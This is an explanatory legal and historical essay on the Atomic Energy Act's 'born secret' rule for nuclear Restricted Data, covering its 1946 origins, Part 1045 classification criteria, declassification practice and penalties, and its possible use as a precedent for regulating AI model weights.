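# The Born-Secret Rule of the Atomic Energy Act as a Precedent for Controlling Knowledge and AI Model Weights

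## What "born secret" means and how the rule arose

In United States law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists and stays secret until the government releases it. No official has to read or stamp it first. Lawyers and historians call such information "born secret" or "born classified". The rule comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and replaced with a new version in 1954. The Act calls the secret category Restricted Data, which covers the design, making and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the plutonium and enriched uranium that go into them, and the use of those materials to produce energy. The government reads the rule as binding private citizens as well as its own employees, even citizens who worked the information out for themselves.

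The government has seldom applied the rule to private individuals. It last did so in 2001, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), a bulletin from the Federation of American Scientists. The rule has nonetheless begun to attract attention outside the nuclear field. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of ways to restrict dangerous artificial intelligence, treats the Act as a ready precedent for classifying AI research.

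### Secrecy by decision and secrecy by definition

Most American state secrets are instead classified under an executive order, in which the president sets the levels of secrecy (Confidential, Secret, Top Secret), the subjects they may cover and the officials who may apply them. Agencies write the handling rules to match, and statutes, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917, set the penalties. Historian Alex Wellerstein's *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* (2022) traces this system to a 1940 order by Franklin Roosevelt. The Energy Department's *History of Classification and Declassification* (Office of Nuclear and National Security Information, 1996) counts nine such orders up to 1995, which variously loosened and tightened the system.

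Under ordinary classification, information is classified only once an official with the right authority judges that it meets the criteria in the order. This power applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls.

Information can be Restricted Data without an official classifying it. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that information belongs to the category from its origin if it fits the statutory definition. Officials can remove information from the category but cannot add to it. Quist notes in a footnote that someone at the Department of Energy must still judge whether a given fact fits the definition. Wellerstein describes the official's job as identifying Restricted Data in a document rather than declaring the document to be Restricted Data.

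Nobody can break ordinary classification rules until an official has classified the information, but under the Atomic Energy Act a person can hold a secret that no official has ever seen. Officials also weigh the danger of disclosure at different points under the two systems. They weigh it both when classifying and when declassifying ordinary information but, at least in theory, only when declassifying Restricted Data.

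### Physicists, then the Army

Physicists were the first people to keep nuclear secrets, and they did so without any government asking them to. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons split the uranium atom. Within months, further experiments suggested that an extremely powerful bomb was possible. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré then at Columbia University, began pressing colleagues in America, Britain and France to hold back their results. He proposed that they send papers to journals as usual, to secure credit for their discoveries, but ask the editors to delay printing. The plan failed that year, partly because Szilard and the leading French group communicated badly and partly because some American physicists saw no need for it.

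Szilard withheld one of his own papers in February 1940. In April an admiral observing a meeting of the government's uranium committee told the scientists that the government would do nothing and that they should impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. By June the physicist Gregory Breit had set up a reviewing committee under the National Research Council. It read papers on fission before publication and sent the sensitive ones to a small circle of researchers, on the understanding that journals would print them later under their original dates.

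Quist gives evidence that the voluntary secrecy both worked and failed. American physicists withheld a measurement indicating that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks publication might have changed the German programme significantly, which is a reasonable conjecture. But the scheme depended on everyone's cooperation. After a Princeton physicist held back a paper on plutonium, the *Physical Review* printed a report by a Berkeley group that contained a clue to the same idea, and the British government protested through its embassy. A Soviet expert also noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing and concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret.

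The government then built on what the scientists had started. The National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body created in June 1940 to bring scientists into weapons work, required oaths and secrecy pledges and gave each researcher only the information he needed for his own task. Quist argues that scientific administrators, not generals, introduced this rigid compartmentalisation to persuade the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. The Army's Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, made the system stricter and extended it to the staff of many private companies and universities, something no earlier American secrecy programme had done.

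Even so, wartime secrecy bound people through their jobs. According to *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012), officials during the war assumed that nuclear secrecy covered only what government employees had produced. For everyone else, the government relied on the Office of Censorship, which asked newspapers to avoid the subject of atomic energy but had no legal power to compel them.

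### The fight over the 1946 Act

After the war, Congress had to decide what would replace these arrangements. The first proposal, the War Department's May–Johnson bill of October 1945, would have let a new commission regulate sensitive nuclear information and punish those who broke its rules. Scientists from the Manhattan Project campaigned against the bill, and their success surprised many people. They insisted that there was no secret to keep, because any country with good physicists and enough money could make the same discoveries, and that secrecy would mostly slow down research at home.

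Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival bill on 20 December 1945, and its original section on information had almost the opposite purpose. *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (Esposito, 2008) quotes its aim as "the free dissemination of basic scientific information". McMahon's draft would have let basic science, including results, circulate freely, but not "related technical information", which covered the techniques for achieving those results. Any remaining secrets would fall under the Espionage Act like other military secrets. Wellerstein compares this to tanks, since the idea of a tank is open to everybody but the specifications of a particular model may be secret.

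The distinction did not survive the hearings. One witness told the Senate committee that basic knowledge and practical know-how run into each other "in indescribable confusion". Military officials shared that doubt, and they also believed that the Espionage Act did not properly protect information as such. Then, early in 1946, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, leaked to the press news of a small Soviet spy ring in Canada. The committee added the new secrecy provision in April, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data. The section, originally titled "Dissemination of Information", was called "Control of Information" when President Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946.

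Congress also had reason to cover power stations and bombs in the same law. Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the committee, said in January 1946 that he could not recall any scientific witness who thought the peaceful and military uses could be separated. Groves had testified that obtaining the uranium or plutonium was the hardest task in making a bomb. If Groves was right, a law confined to weapons would have left out the hardest part of making them.

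### What Congress meant by "all data"

The definition in the 1946 Act covers "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to make power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". The Act also set severe penalties, which until 1969 included death.

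Congress chose this breadth deliberately, because it wanted wide secrecy but also feared an agency that might keep extending its own powers. According to Wellerstein, the legislators therefore set secrecy at its maximum and let the Commission only reduce it. McMahon, the clause's sponsor, defended it by saying that the Commission "can only reduce—it can not enlarge—the scope of the crime". He saw the rule partly as a restraint on the executive, though it now looks like an extreme grant of executive power.

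It is less certain that the drafters meant "all data" to include ideas that private people had thought up on their own. In his 2012 article, Wellerstein calls the Act vague on this point, but notes that it was not uncommon for readers at the time to think it covered private weapon designs. In a passage from his later book, quoted in *How nuclear information has been hidden* (Harris, 2021), he describes the statute as "open to the interpretation" that weapons information is born secret. In 2022 he wrote that the very literal reading of "all data" took hold over the years. Yet in Restricted Data's *About the blog*, he stresses that the wording was deliberately expansive, since Congress could have written "all data created by the government" and did not.

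These statements are compatible. Congress chose the broadest wording it could find, and that wording covered private people even though no clause explicitly addressed them. There was probably no worked-out theory behind it. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that about three people had probably written and proofread the clause.

The problem of private work had come up before the Act passed. Nine physicists and chemists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, wrote a book about nuclear energy from published sources and sent it to a publisher early in 1946. When reviewers warned that the War Department might object to parts of it, the scientists called a press conference to denounce scientific censorship. The Manhattan Project's declassification office had never handled a manuscript from outside. It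 consulted the director of Los Alamos, who urged the War Department to say only that the book did not involve the project's work. Groves still insisted on a deletion, and the scientists agreed to it. The new Act did not make their legal position clear.

Three decades later, in the 1979 lawsuit over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, the government offered its own justification. Its lawyers argued that born classification was "not so surprising" given the circumstances of 1946, according to a column in the New York Law Journal. Congress was then making the production of fissionable material a government monopoly. The argument has some merit. Quist also observes that for many years nearly all American atomic information originated in government facilities, so a rule making it secret at birth mostly described existing practice. By contrast, private firms developed much of the technology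 for conventional weapons themselves and then tried to sell it to the government. But the government's argument depends on the monopoly, which lasted eight years.

### What changed in 1954

In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme to help other countries use nuclear energy. American companies also wanted to build power reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 served both purposes. In 1946 Congress had assumed that helping a country build reactors would also help it towards a bomb. In 1954 it accepted that risk and relied on safeguards to stop material from being diverted to weapons.

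Congress barely changed the definition of Restricted Data, and information was still born secret. It added the word "design", so the weapons clause now covers "design, manufacture, or utilization". It also replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", chiefly so that the term could include fuel for fusion reactors, and changed "power" to "energy".

Congress loosened the test for declassifying information. Previously, the Commission could release only information whose publication would not adversely affect national defence, which is hard to guarantee for any fact. Under the new test, it could release information if publication would not involve "undue risk", which allows benefits to be weighed against dangers. This test is still the law, as shown in the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2162*. Congress also required the Commission to review Restricted Data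 continuously, and the provision refers to declassified "areas", so the Commission can declassify a whole area at once instead of deciding document by document. Congress also added industrial progress and public understanding to scientific progress as reasons for letting information circulate.

The Act did not give companies a right to see Restricted Data for commercial purposes, so in April 1955 the Commission set up a system of access permits for businesses. Over the next two decades, the Commission also declassified a great deal of information. Quist reports that some of it helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than anyone had expected. For most of that time, the government understood the Act to bar it from reclassifying information it had released.

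The 1954 Act opened the nuclear field to private companies but, somewhat oddly, kept a secrecy rule whose best justification had been the state's monopoly on that field. From then on, useful and even profitable nuclear knowledge could arise where no official was watching.

### Author, source and use

The born-secret rule is a context-independent control, which means it applies to the information itself, whatever the circumstances. Someone designing a control could, however, sensibly ignore some circumstances and not others.

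On the government's reading, information can be Restricted Data whoever produces it, so the rule treats a government chemist, a company engineer and a student in the same way. The 1954 Act implies that the category includes even information from foreign atomic programmes. Ordinary classification, by contrast, depends on the government's connection with the information.

Another question is where the author got the information, which could be from a stolen file, from calculation, or from encyclopaedias and published papers. In the 1979 case, the government argued that a writer's original work could still be Restricted Data. Taken far enough, this argument leads to the doctrine of compilation, under which public facts may become secret when someone combines them.

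The definition of Restricted Data also doesn't depend on what the information is used for, so the same fact has the same status in a weapons laboratory, a power company and an anti-war pamphlet. A company with a permit may use Restricted Data in its business, but the data remains Restricted Data. A person's intent in disclosing it can affect whether the disclosure is a crime, but not whether the information is Restricted Data.

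The Act now also contains a control that considers context, such as who produced the information and whether it is already public. In 1981 Congress created a weaker category, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, partly to regain some control over facts that the government had declassified too freely. The Energy Department's regulations limit the category to government information and exempt documents that are already widely available, for instance in a public library. Congress also required that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm. Legislators therefore chose to ignore context in the born-secret rule, and the subject of nuclear energy did not force them to.

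### Speech stopped in advance, and files that cannot be called back

A control on private knowledge soon runs into the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and in particular into the law of prior restraint. A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. The alternative is to let people publish and punish them afterwards if they have broken the law. Punishment comes after the public has heard the speech, whereas a successful restraint keeps the public from hearing it and judging whether the government was right to object. American courts therefore presume that a direct prior restraint is unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government must show that the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. The born-secret rule fits awkwardly with this presumption because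 it forbids a person who produces Restricted Data to pass it to anyone without clearance, even before a judge or official has looked at the particular text.

Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how an AI model responds. They are stored in a file, usually a very large one. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model and alter it, for example by training it further until it no longer refuses certain requests. A company that keeps the file on its own machines and serves users over the internet can correct the model, watch for misuse or switch it off. It gives up that control when it releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The company can delete the file from its website, but copies on other people's disks will still work without any connection to the company, and people can copy them again without loss. Lewis Strauss, a chairman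 of the Atomic Energy Commission, held much the same view of nuclear information. In the version Wellerstein gave D'Agostino, "a secret once released is released forever".

Model weights differ somewhat from a secret on paper, though. Wellerstein pointed out in the same interview that written information is seldom enough to build anything. A state that wants nuclear weapons also needs skilled people, materials and a huge industrial plant, so he thinks the secrets are worth less than the American system implies. He made an exception for computer viruses, because the written code is already the finished technology. A weights file seems to resemble both cases in part. It is software that is ready to run, but any hazardous expertise drawn from it is still advice, which a person would need real materials and skill to carry out. An official can also read a weapons document and compare it with the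 statute, but nobody can read the numbers in a weights file and see what expertise they hold.

The nuclear precedent raises the question of whether law can usefully control knowledge itself, regardless of who has it or how they got it. If it can, the next question is whether a file of model weights counts as knowledge of that kind.

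## Deciding what counts as secret nuclear knowledge, and when to release it

The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons secret from birth. The Department of Energy decides whether a particular equation or paragraph qualifies, under a regulation called 10 CFR Part 1045. According to the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, the government's online copy of the regulation, the present version dates from December 2018, and the Department amended it twice in 2023. The regulation repeats the Act's definition of Restricted Data and sets out how officials are to apply it.

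### From definition to decision

New information that fits the definition is presumed secret at once. The presumption lasts until the Director of the Department's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination". To keep the information secret, the Director must conclude both that it fits the definition and that its unauthorised release would cause "undue risk to the common defense and security".

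Under the statute, officials weigh harm only when they declassify information, but Part 1045 requires them to weigh it in their first decision about that information. The two are legally compatible because finding that new information poses no undue risk amounts to declassifying it immediately. In practice, though, information that was born secret stays secret only if an official who has reviewed it can explain the danger.

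The Director first rules out forbidden purposes. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. They also may not use an improper level of secrecy to limit a document's circulation, or withhold information that concerns only the environment or public or worker health and safety. Most of these prohibitions depend on the official's motive, which an outsider can rarely prove.

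Next come two lists of subjects, one presumed secret and the other presumed open. They give the Director a starting point, and anyone who wants a different result has to argue against the presumption. The Director then weighs seven criteria:

1. whether the information is so widely known, or so readily apparent to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would make people doubt the classification system;
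2. whether publication would help someone develop countermeasures to an American weapon or otherwise jeopardise it;
3. whether it would significantly help potential adversaries to develop nuclear weapons, produce the materials or make other military use of nuclear energy;
4. whether it would help terrorists to develop a weapon, produce nuclear materials or use them in an attack;
5. whether publication would damage American foreign relations;
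6. whether publication would benefit the public welfare, including public discussion, education and economic growth;
7. whether publication would help a government programme by cutting its costs or improving public acceptance of it.

The regulation assigns no weights to these criteria. Wide knowledge, public benefit and savings to a programme favour openness, and the rest favour secrecy. The wording also treats two similar dangers differently, since help to a potential adversary counts only if it is significant, whereas any help to terrorists counts.

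When it is unclear whether information is Restricted Data, people must protect it until the Director rules. The Director, however, cannot classify it if significant doubt remains about the need to do so.

Information that stays secret is classified as Confidential if its disclosure would cause undue risk, Secret if it would cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it would cause exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage in each case.

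The Department then writes the decision into a classification guide, a detailed record of which facts about a subject are secret and at what level. Trained employees called derivative classifiers compare documents with the guides. A classifier who finds no guide or marked source that fits must pass the question up, and everyone must protect the document as at least Secret in the meantime. The Director has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance covers the document and, if it doesn't, must report a new determination within 90 days of receiving the document. The regulation calls the facts "information" and whatever carries them "matter", a term broad enough that it might include a file of model weights.

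### Presumed secret and presumed open

Six subjects are presumed secret: the detailed design and functioning of nuclear explosives, including retired ones; the properties of materials in nuclear explosions, when the data is useful mainly for weapons work; the vulnerabilities of American weapons; the deployment and performance of those weapons; critical details of producing nuclear material; and features of military reactors that civilian reactors do not share.

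The open list has fourteen entries. The first is basic science, which under the regulation includes theoretical and experimental physics, mathematics and engineering. Others cover magnetic confinement fusion, civilian power reactors, uranium and thorium ores, the general effects of nuclear weapons, and the dates, places and approximate yields of American tests. Information solely about health, safety or the environment is also presumed open, as are the types of waste that the Department's weapons plants produced.

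Much of what the Act covers is open in practice. One part of the Act's definition covers the use of nuclear material to produce energy, which, read literally, includes every nuclear power station. But the regulation presumes that civilian reactors and their fuel cycle are unclassified, except for uranium enrichment technology. Military reactors are the main subject that remains secret under that part of the definition.

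Several subjects appear on both lists at different levels of detail. A general description of how a plant makes nuclear material is presumed open, while details of the critical steps are presumed secret. The approximate yield of a test is open, but the yield of a particular weapon in service is usually secret. An official has to judge how detailed a text is as well as what it is about, and no list can settle that in advance. The regulation leaves room for this judgment by defining "generally" to mean as a rule, though not in every case.

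### Where circumstances count

Under Part 1045, the born-secret rule still applies to information at its creation, regardless of context. Context matters later, when the Director makes a decision and must consider what the public already knows, what adversaries could do with the information and what the country would gain from discussing it. The procedure also depends on who generated the information, since only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information.

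When new information turns up in a subject area that the government has already declassified, the Director may classify it under the seven criteria unless it has spread widely in the open literature.

The criteria still leave out the author's motives and sources. They depend instead on the state of the world, which can change while the information stays the same. A fact that officials rightly kept secret in 1950 may be common knowledge now.

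This flexibility helps only people whose work an official sees. On its face, the regulation applies to anyone who generates potentially restricted information, and anyone who wants to publish such material must have the Department review it first. A private author who never asks for a review may keep holding presumptively secret information that the Director would have quickly cleared.

### Open facts that become secret together

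Under the doctrine of compilation, officials can classify a combination of unclassified facts. Part 1045 divides the doctrine into two cases. In "association", a few different facts, combined in a specific way, produce a classified statement. The regulation uses "compilation" only for the second case, in which a large number of often similar facts gain enough value from their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" to merit classification.

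Association is the easier of the two to defend. If a report gives the number of items one factory made and, in another chapter, that factory's share of national production, a reader can work out the national total. If that total is secret, it makes sense to protect the report too.

The argument for classifying large collections is that they save work. A good survey of scattered papers could spare a weapons programme months of searching. But every textbook also saves its readers work, and the regulation sets no limit on how much a collection may save. A survey can therefore be classified for being thorough, which means a careless survey may be safer to publish than a careful one.

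The regulation partly guards against overuse by limiting who decides. A derivative classifier may classify an association, but may classify a large collection only if a guide already covers it. Otherwise, the Director or, for some military information, a Defense Department official decides. Officials never mark individual paragraphs of a document classified by compilation, presumably because no paragraph is secret by itself, so the author cannot fix the problem by cutting a single sentence.

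### Transfers to other secret categories

Some information leaves the Restricted Data category but stays classified as Formerly Restricted Data. The Energy and Defense departments can jointly move information into this category if it relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons and if the safeguards for ordinary classified information would protect it adequately. The armed forces can then handle it much like their other secrets, but the stricter rules for Restricted Data still apply to sharing it with foreign countries.

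The idea goes back at least to 1948, when the Atomic Energy Commission approved a plan for "Type B" Restricted Data, according to Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*. This data concerned the military's use of atomic weapons rather than their design or production, and people with only military clearances could receive it.

The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can make a similar transfer for the intelligence agencies, moving information about other countries' nuclear programmes into a category called Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information. The category excludes the British and Canadian programmes, as well as American secrets shared with other nations. Officials can transfer only information that is already Restricted Data, so a foreign scientist's discovery can be secret under American law before the foreign government decides whether to publish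 it.

Officials can reverse either kind of transfer. Both departments must agree to declassify Formerly Restricted Data. Foreign nuclear information loses its special status when the Energy Department declassifies comparable American data.

### How information gets out

An official who classifies information under an executive order can set a date or event after which it is automatically declassified. Restricted Data, and information transferred from it into either of two other categories, stays classified until an authorised person declassifies it, however old it is.

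The Department reviews its classification guides at least once every five years and declassifies any information in them that no longer meets the criteria the Director uses for new information. Requests under the Freedom of Information Act can also lead to a line-by-line review of particular documents, and agencies are supposed to periodically review holdings likely to interest the public.

Members of the public can propose a declassification by writing to the Energy Department and describing the information, and they may give reasons. This is awkward for people without a clearance, who may never have seen the information. People with access are in a better position. Under the regulation, they are "encouraged and expected" to challenge bad classifications, employees who do so are protected from retaliation, and a first response is due within 60 days. But the Energy Department decides the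 final administrative appeal or, for some military information, the Defense Department does. The interagency panel that hears appeals over ordinary classified information has no jurisdiction over Restricted Data.

A leak does not automatically declassify information. If a disclosure is sufficiently authoritative or credible, the head of the Department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security will consider declassifying the information. Until it is declassified, everyone with access must follow the "no comment" rule, which forbids them to confirm or expand on the classification or accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature. They must also get a review before copying such material, even from a newspaper, into their own documents.

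The no-comment rule makes sense where published accounts conflict, because a foreign engineer who had read five versions would learn a great deal if an American weapons scientist pointed to the right one. But the rule also prevents the people best able to correct a mistaken public claim from doing so, and makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials are protecting a real secret or an old error.

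The leak rule is in some tension with the criterion about widely known information. Wide knowledge of a fact counts against classifying it, but a single disclosure, however public, does not by itself declassify it. If it did, any employee with a grievance could declassify information by leaking it. Because the decision is left to officials, the law may treat something as secret for years after interested readers have learned it.

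### Declassification since 1945

Officials had to think about what to release almost as soon as the bomb existed. Quist counts the destruction of Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information, because it revealed that a uranium bomb worked. Nagasaki revealed that a plutonium bomb worked too. Two days later, on 11 August 1945, the government published the Smyth Report, the physicist Henry Smyth's general account of the wartime project.

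Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to General Groves, wrote three tests for what the report could include. A fact met the first if it helped readers understand the project or was of real scientific interest. It met the second if competent scientists already knew it or could guess it. It met the third if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if a small group of scientists, 15 at most, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. Quist says that a fact had to meet all three, although the wording he quotes joins the last two with "or". Either way, the test about rediscovery was more precise than the present criterion about what is "readily apparent", because it specified the number of people and the time required.

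In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a general policy. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, among them Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, met in Pasadena on 13 November and reported four days later. They thought close control of scientific information was probably justified if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that it would weaken the country disastrously over perhaps twenty years. Their criteria for release included scientific progress, existing knowledge outside the project and ease of rediscovery. They listed military security, America's position in international negotiations and its patents as reasons against release. They considered and rejected "information that cannot be kept secret" as a further reason for release.

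President Truman approved the policy, and the first declassification guide followed on 30 March 1946. At first the Army forbade publication of anything the guide didn't specifically list as open. Scientists complained that the committee had meant to leave details to expert reviewers, and they soon got their way. That August, the four senior reviewers went further than Tolman's committee had. They told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information" and that even trying to do so for a year or two was bad for the country.

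The Manhattan Project had declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946, when the Atomic Energy Commission took over. During 1947, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents for the Commission and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them. This high proportion may not be representative of the project's files as a whole, because the reviewers probably saw many papers that someone already wanted to publish.

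The strict standard of the 1946 Act still applied then, and the Commission's second Director of Classification said it was hard to conclude that any release met it. Two early practices resemble parts of Part 1045. In March 1947 the Commission told its staff that, for certain topics, publication abroad since the first guide did not authorize them to declassify information at home. In 1948 it let laboratory directors release unclassified reports in fields with a "low probability" of containing secrets, without sending each one to headquarters. The present list of open subjects follows much the same principle.

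Congress replaced the strict standard with the "undue risk" test in 1954, and its later changes have been narrower. According to notes in the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, in October 1992 Congress authorised the President to publish Restricted Data about the American nuclear stockpile if the former Soviet republics in the Commonwealth of Independent States agreed to a reciprocal release. It repealed the provision two years later. A 1996 provision dealt with reviewing certain documents before declassification, and laws of 1998 and 1999 require agencies to follow a special plan when reviewing historical records classified under executive orders.

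### An essay taken through the procedure

A hypothetical case shows how much judgement the procedure requires. A university physicist with no clearance or government contract writes a magazine essay on whether inspectors could verify a treaty to dismantle nuclear warheads. Most of the essay covers basic physics and the public history of nuclear testing. One passage criticises safety at a weapons plant. Two pages contain the physicist's own reasoning, based on published papers, about how a type of weapon works.

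The two pages clearly fall within the definition, since they concern weapon design. The basic physics is less certain. The definition covers data "concerning" design, and one official could argue that this includes physics used to explain a weapon, while another could argue that the same physics is taught in any university physics course. Whatever part falls within the definition is already presumed secret, although nobody in government has read it.

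If the physicist submits the essay, the officials cannot lawfully classify it to avoid embarrassment over its criticism of the plant. They could still disagree about whether the passage bears "solely" on safety. If it mentions a feature of the weapons to explain an accident risk, a cautious reviewer might say that it also concerns design and so loses the protection for safety information.

Most of the essay is presumed open because it covers basic science and general facts about past tests. The entry relevant to the two difficult pages, "Detailed designs, specifications, and functional descriptions", is grammatically ambiguous. One reviewer might apply "detailed" to all three nouns and conclude that the entry doesn't cover a broad explanation. Another might apply it only to designs and conclude that any description of how the weapon functions is presumed secret.

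The officials then apply the seven criteria. The physicist worked only from published papers, which suggests that the result is readily apparent to knowledgeable observers. But few people may have both the training and the patience to do the same, so a second reader could reasonably find that the essay reveals something new. The officials might also disagree about which adversary to consider. Two pages of general reasoning would hardly help a country with an established weapons programme but might save a beginner some effort, and someone has to decide whether that help is significant. For terrorists, the regulation requires only some help, though a practical official would still want to know what terrorists could do with the information.

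Risk to American weapons and damage to foreign relations would probably matter less here, unless the pages described a weakness in a current weapon or an ally's arrangements. Public benefit matters more, since the essay contributes to a debate about a treaty. An official who favours release would say that readers cannot judge claims about verification without some idea of what inspectors would examine. One who favours secrecy would say that the public needs the essay's conclusion but not the two pages. The essay might also help a government verification programme, but the argument for that is weak.

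The two reviewers have now reasonably disagreed at several points. One could argue that this disagreement is itself significant doubt, so the Director must not classify the information. The other could reply that doubt about individual criteria is normal and that the criteria taken together clearly show a need for secrecy. Part 1045 does not define "significant", so it would be hard to call either reading wrong.

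Even if each page passes, the officials must consider the essay as a whole. The testing history and the physicist's reasoning might together imply a classified fact that neither reveals alone. The physicist could perhaps fix that by removing one of them, if someone could explain the problem without disclosing the secret. If the officials still want to classify the essay, they need the signature of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. If the physicist had published the essay without review, the two pages would have kept whatever status they had, and nobody with a clearance could have told readers whether the pages were right.

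### The attempt to give the regulation an expiry date

In 2026 the Energy Department tried to put an expiry date on Part 1045. An executive order of April 2025 had told several agencies to make their energy regulations expire unless renewed. In response, the Department of Energy (2026) published a direct final rule on 29 May, a type of rule that takes effect without further proceedings unless it draws significant objections. The rule covered 28 parts of the Department's regulations. Twenty-one would have expired after one year, but Part 1045 was among seven given five years because they help protect the Department's staff, facilities, materials and information. The rule was to take effect on 13 July 2026, so Part 1045 would have expired on 13 July 2031. The Secretary could have extended that date repeatedly, by up to five years each time.

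Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the Department withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect, so the reported 2031 expiry date has no legal force. The State Attorneys General (2026) had objected that the Department had not justified using the fast procedure for such a significant change. Another commenter had pointed out that regulations might lapse even if the Department failed to hold the public consultations it had promised. An identical proposal, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), was still pending after the withdrawal, with no timetable for a final decision. Part 1045's definitions were still in the eCFR on 6 August.

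The Department defended the rule by arguing that "Simply promising to review rules is insufficient", because an agency without a deadline has too little incentive to review them. The same argument applies fairly well to Restricted Data, which has a five-yearly review but no expiry date. Letting Part 1045 lapse would have removed the published criteria, the list of open subjects and the rule on significant doubt. It would not have released any Restricted Data, because the secrecy comes from the Act, which would have remained in force.

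## Applying the rule to people outside government

The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to pass on Restricted Data if the person doing so has certain intentions or knowledge. It also lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens. Both provisions apply to private citizens, though officials have mostly controlled private work through contracts, permits and requests.

### Crimes and injunctions

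The main offence, in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, covers anyone who has the information, "lawfully or unlawfully". Both a thief and an author who worked out a secret at home can therefore commit it. The table also lists the offences of acquiring Restricted Data, tampering with it, and passing it on as an insider, the last of which is in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*.

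| Section of Title 42 | Act | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison, or a shorter term, a $100,000 fine or both |
| 2274(b) | Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Ten years in prison, a $50,000 fine or both |
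| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure or to secure an advantage | Life in prison, or a shorter term, a $100,000 fine or both |
| 2276 | Removing, hiding, altering or destroying certain records | Intent to injure or to secure an advantage | Life in prison, or a shorter term, a $20,000 fine or both |
| 2277 | Communicating Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, as an insider | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

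Acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only when done with intent, so a reader who merely had reason to expect harm doesn't commit the crime. A separate offence covers tampering with records used in government atomic work, or in work that uses nuclear material, and would rarely apply to a private theorist.

The insiders in section 2277 are current and former government employees, members of the armed forces, contractors, licensees and their staff. Prosecutors do not have to show that an insider meant or expected any harm. An outsider can also violate this section by conspiring to communicate or receive the data.

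In 1999 Congress raised the maximum fine under section 2274(b) to $500,000, five times the maximum for the more serious offence. The next year it retroactively cut the figure to $50,000, which suggests a drafting error. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under sections 2274 to 2276. Until 1990, according to a note in the U.S. Code, they also needed the Attorney General's express direction to prosecute. They can also use other laws, such as the Espionage Act, against the same conduct.

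*42 USC 2280* lets the government seek an injunction. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose role the Energy Department has since taken over, first had to judge that a person "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation of the Act, or of a regulation or order under it. The Attorney General could then ask a court for a temporary or permanent order.

This section has no harm test of its own, so the test comes from the provision that the person is about to violate. For a magazine with no government ties, that is usually section 2274, which requires a judge to consider what the editors intend or have reason to believe. A federal court interpreted that language in 1979.

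### What the speaker must intend or expect

Suppose a retired teacher works out how part of a nuclear weapon functions and mails her notes to her brother. On the government's reading, the notes are Restricted Data. But she has committed no crime under section 2274 unless she intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe that someone would use the notes to do so. A former weapons engineer who mailed the same notes to his brother could face a fine without proof of that intent or belief, if he knew that the notes were Restricted Data and that his brother had no clearance.

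Publication makes the government's case easier because an author who publishes knows that foreign officials can read the result. The wording also covers an advantage to "any foreign nation", including allies, and does not require proof of harm to the United States. Even so, a prosecutor has to convince a jury of what the author had reason to believe, which is harder than convincing an official that a page concerns weapon design.

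The House Committee on Government Operations examined these powers in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The committee made no formal findings on Restricted Data because it was still waiting for papers from the 1979 lawsuit over a magazine article. Its report describes the history and the problems, and includes a study of the born-classified concept by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian.

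At the committee's hearings, Department witnesses acknowledged that no statute forbids the mere possession of Restricted Data. The committee concluded that private citizens who thought they might possess some could not be required to submit it for clearance. Part 1045 does require a review before publication, but most of the sanctions listed in the eCFR are administrative, such as reprimand, suspension or dismissal, which have little effect on someone the government doesn't employ. The eCFR lists civil and criminal penalties only for actions that lead to misclassification.

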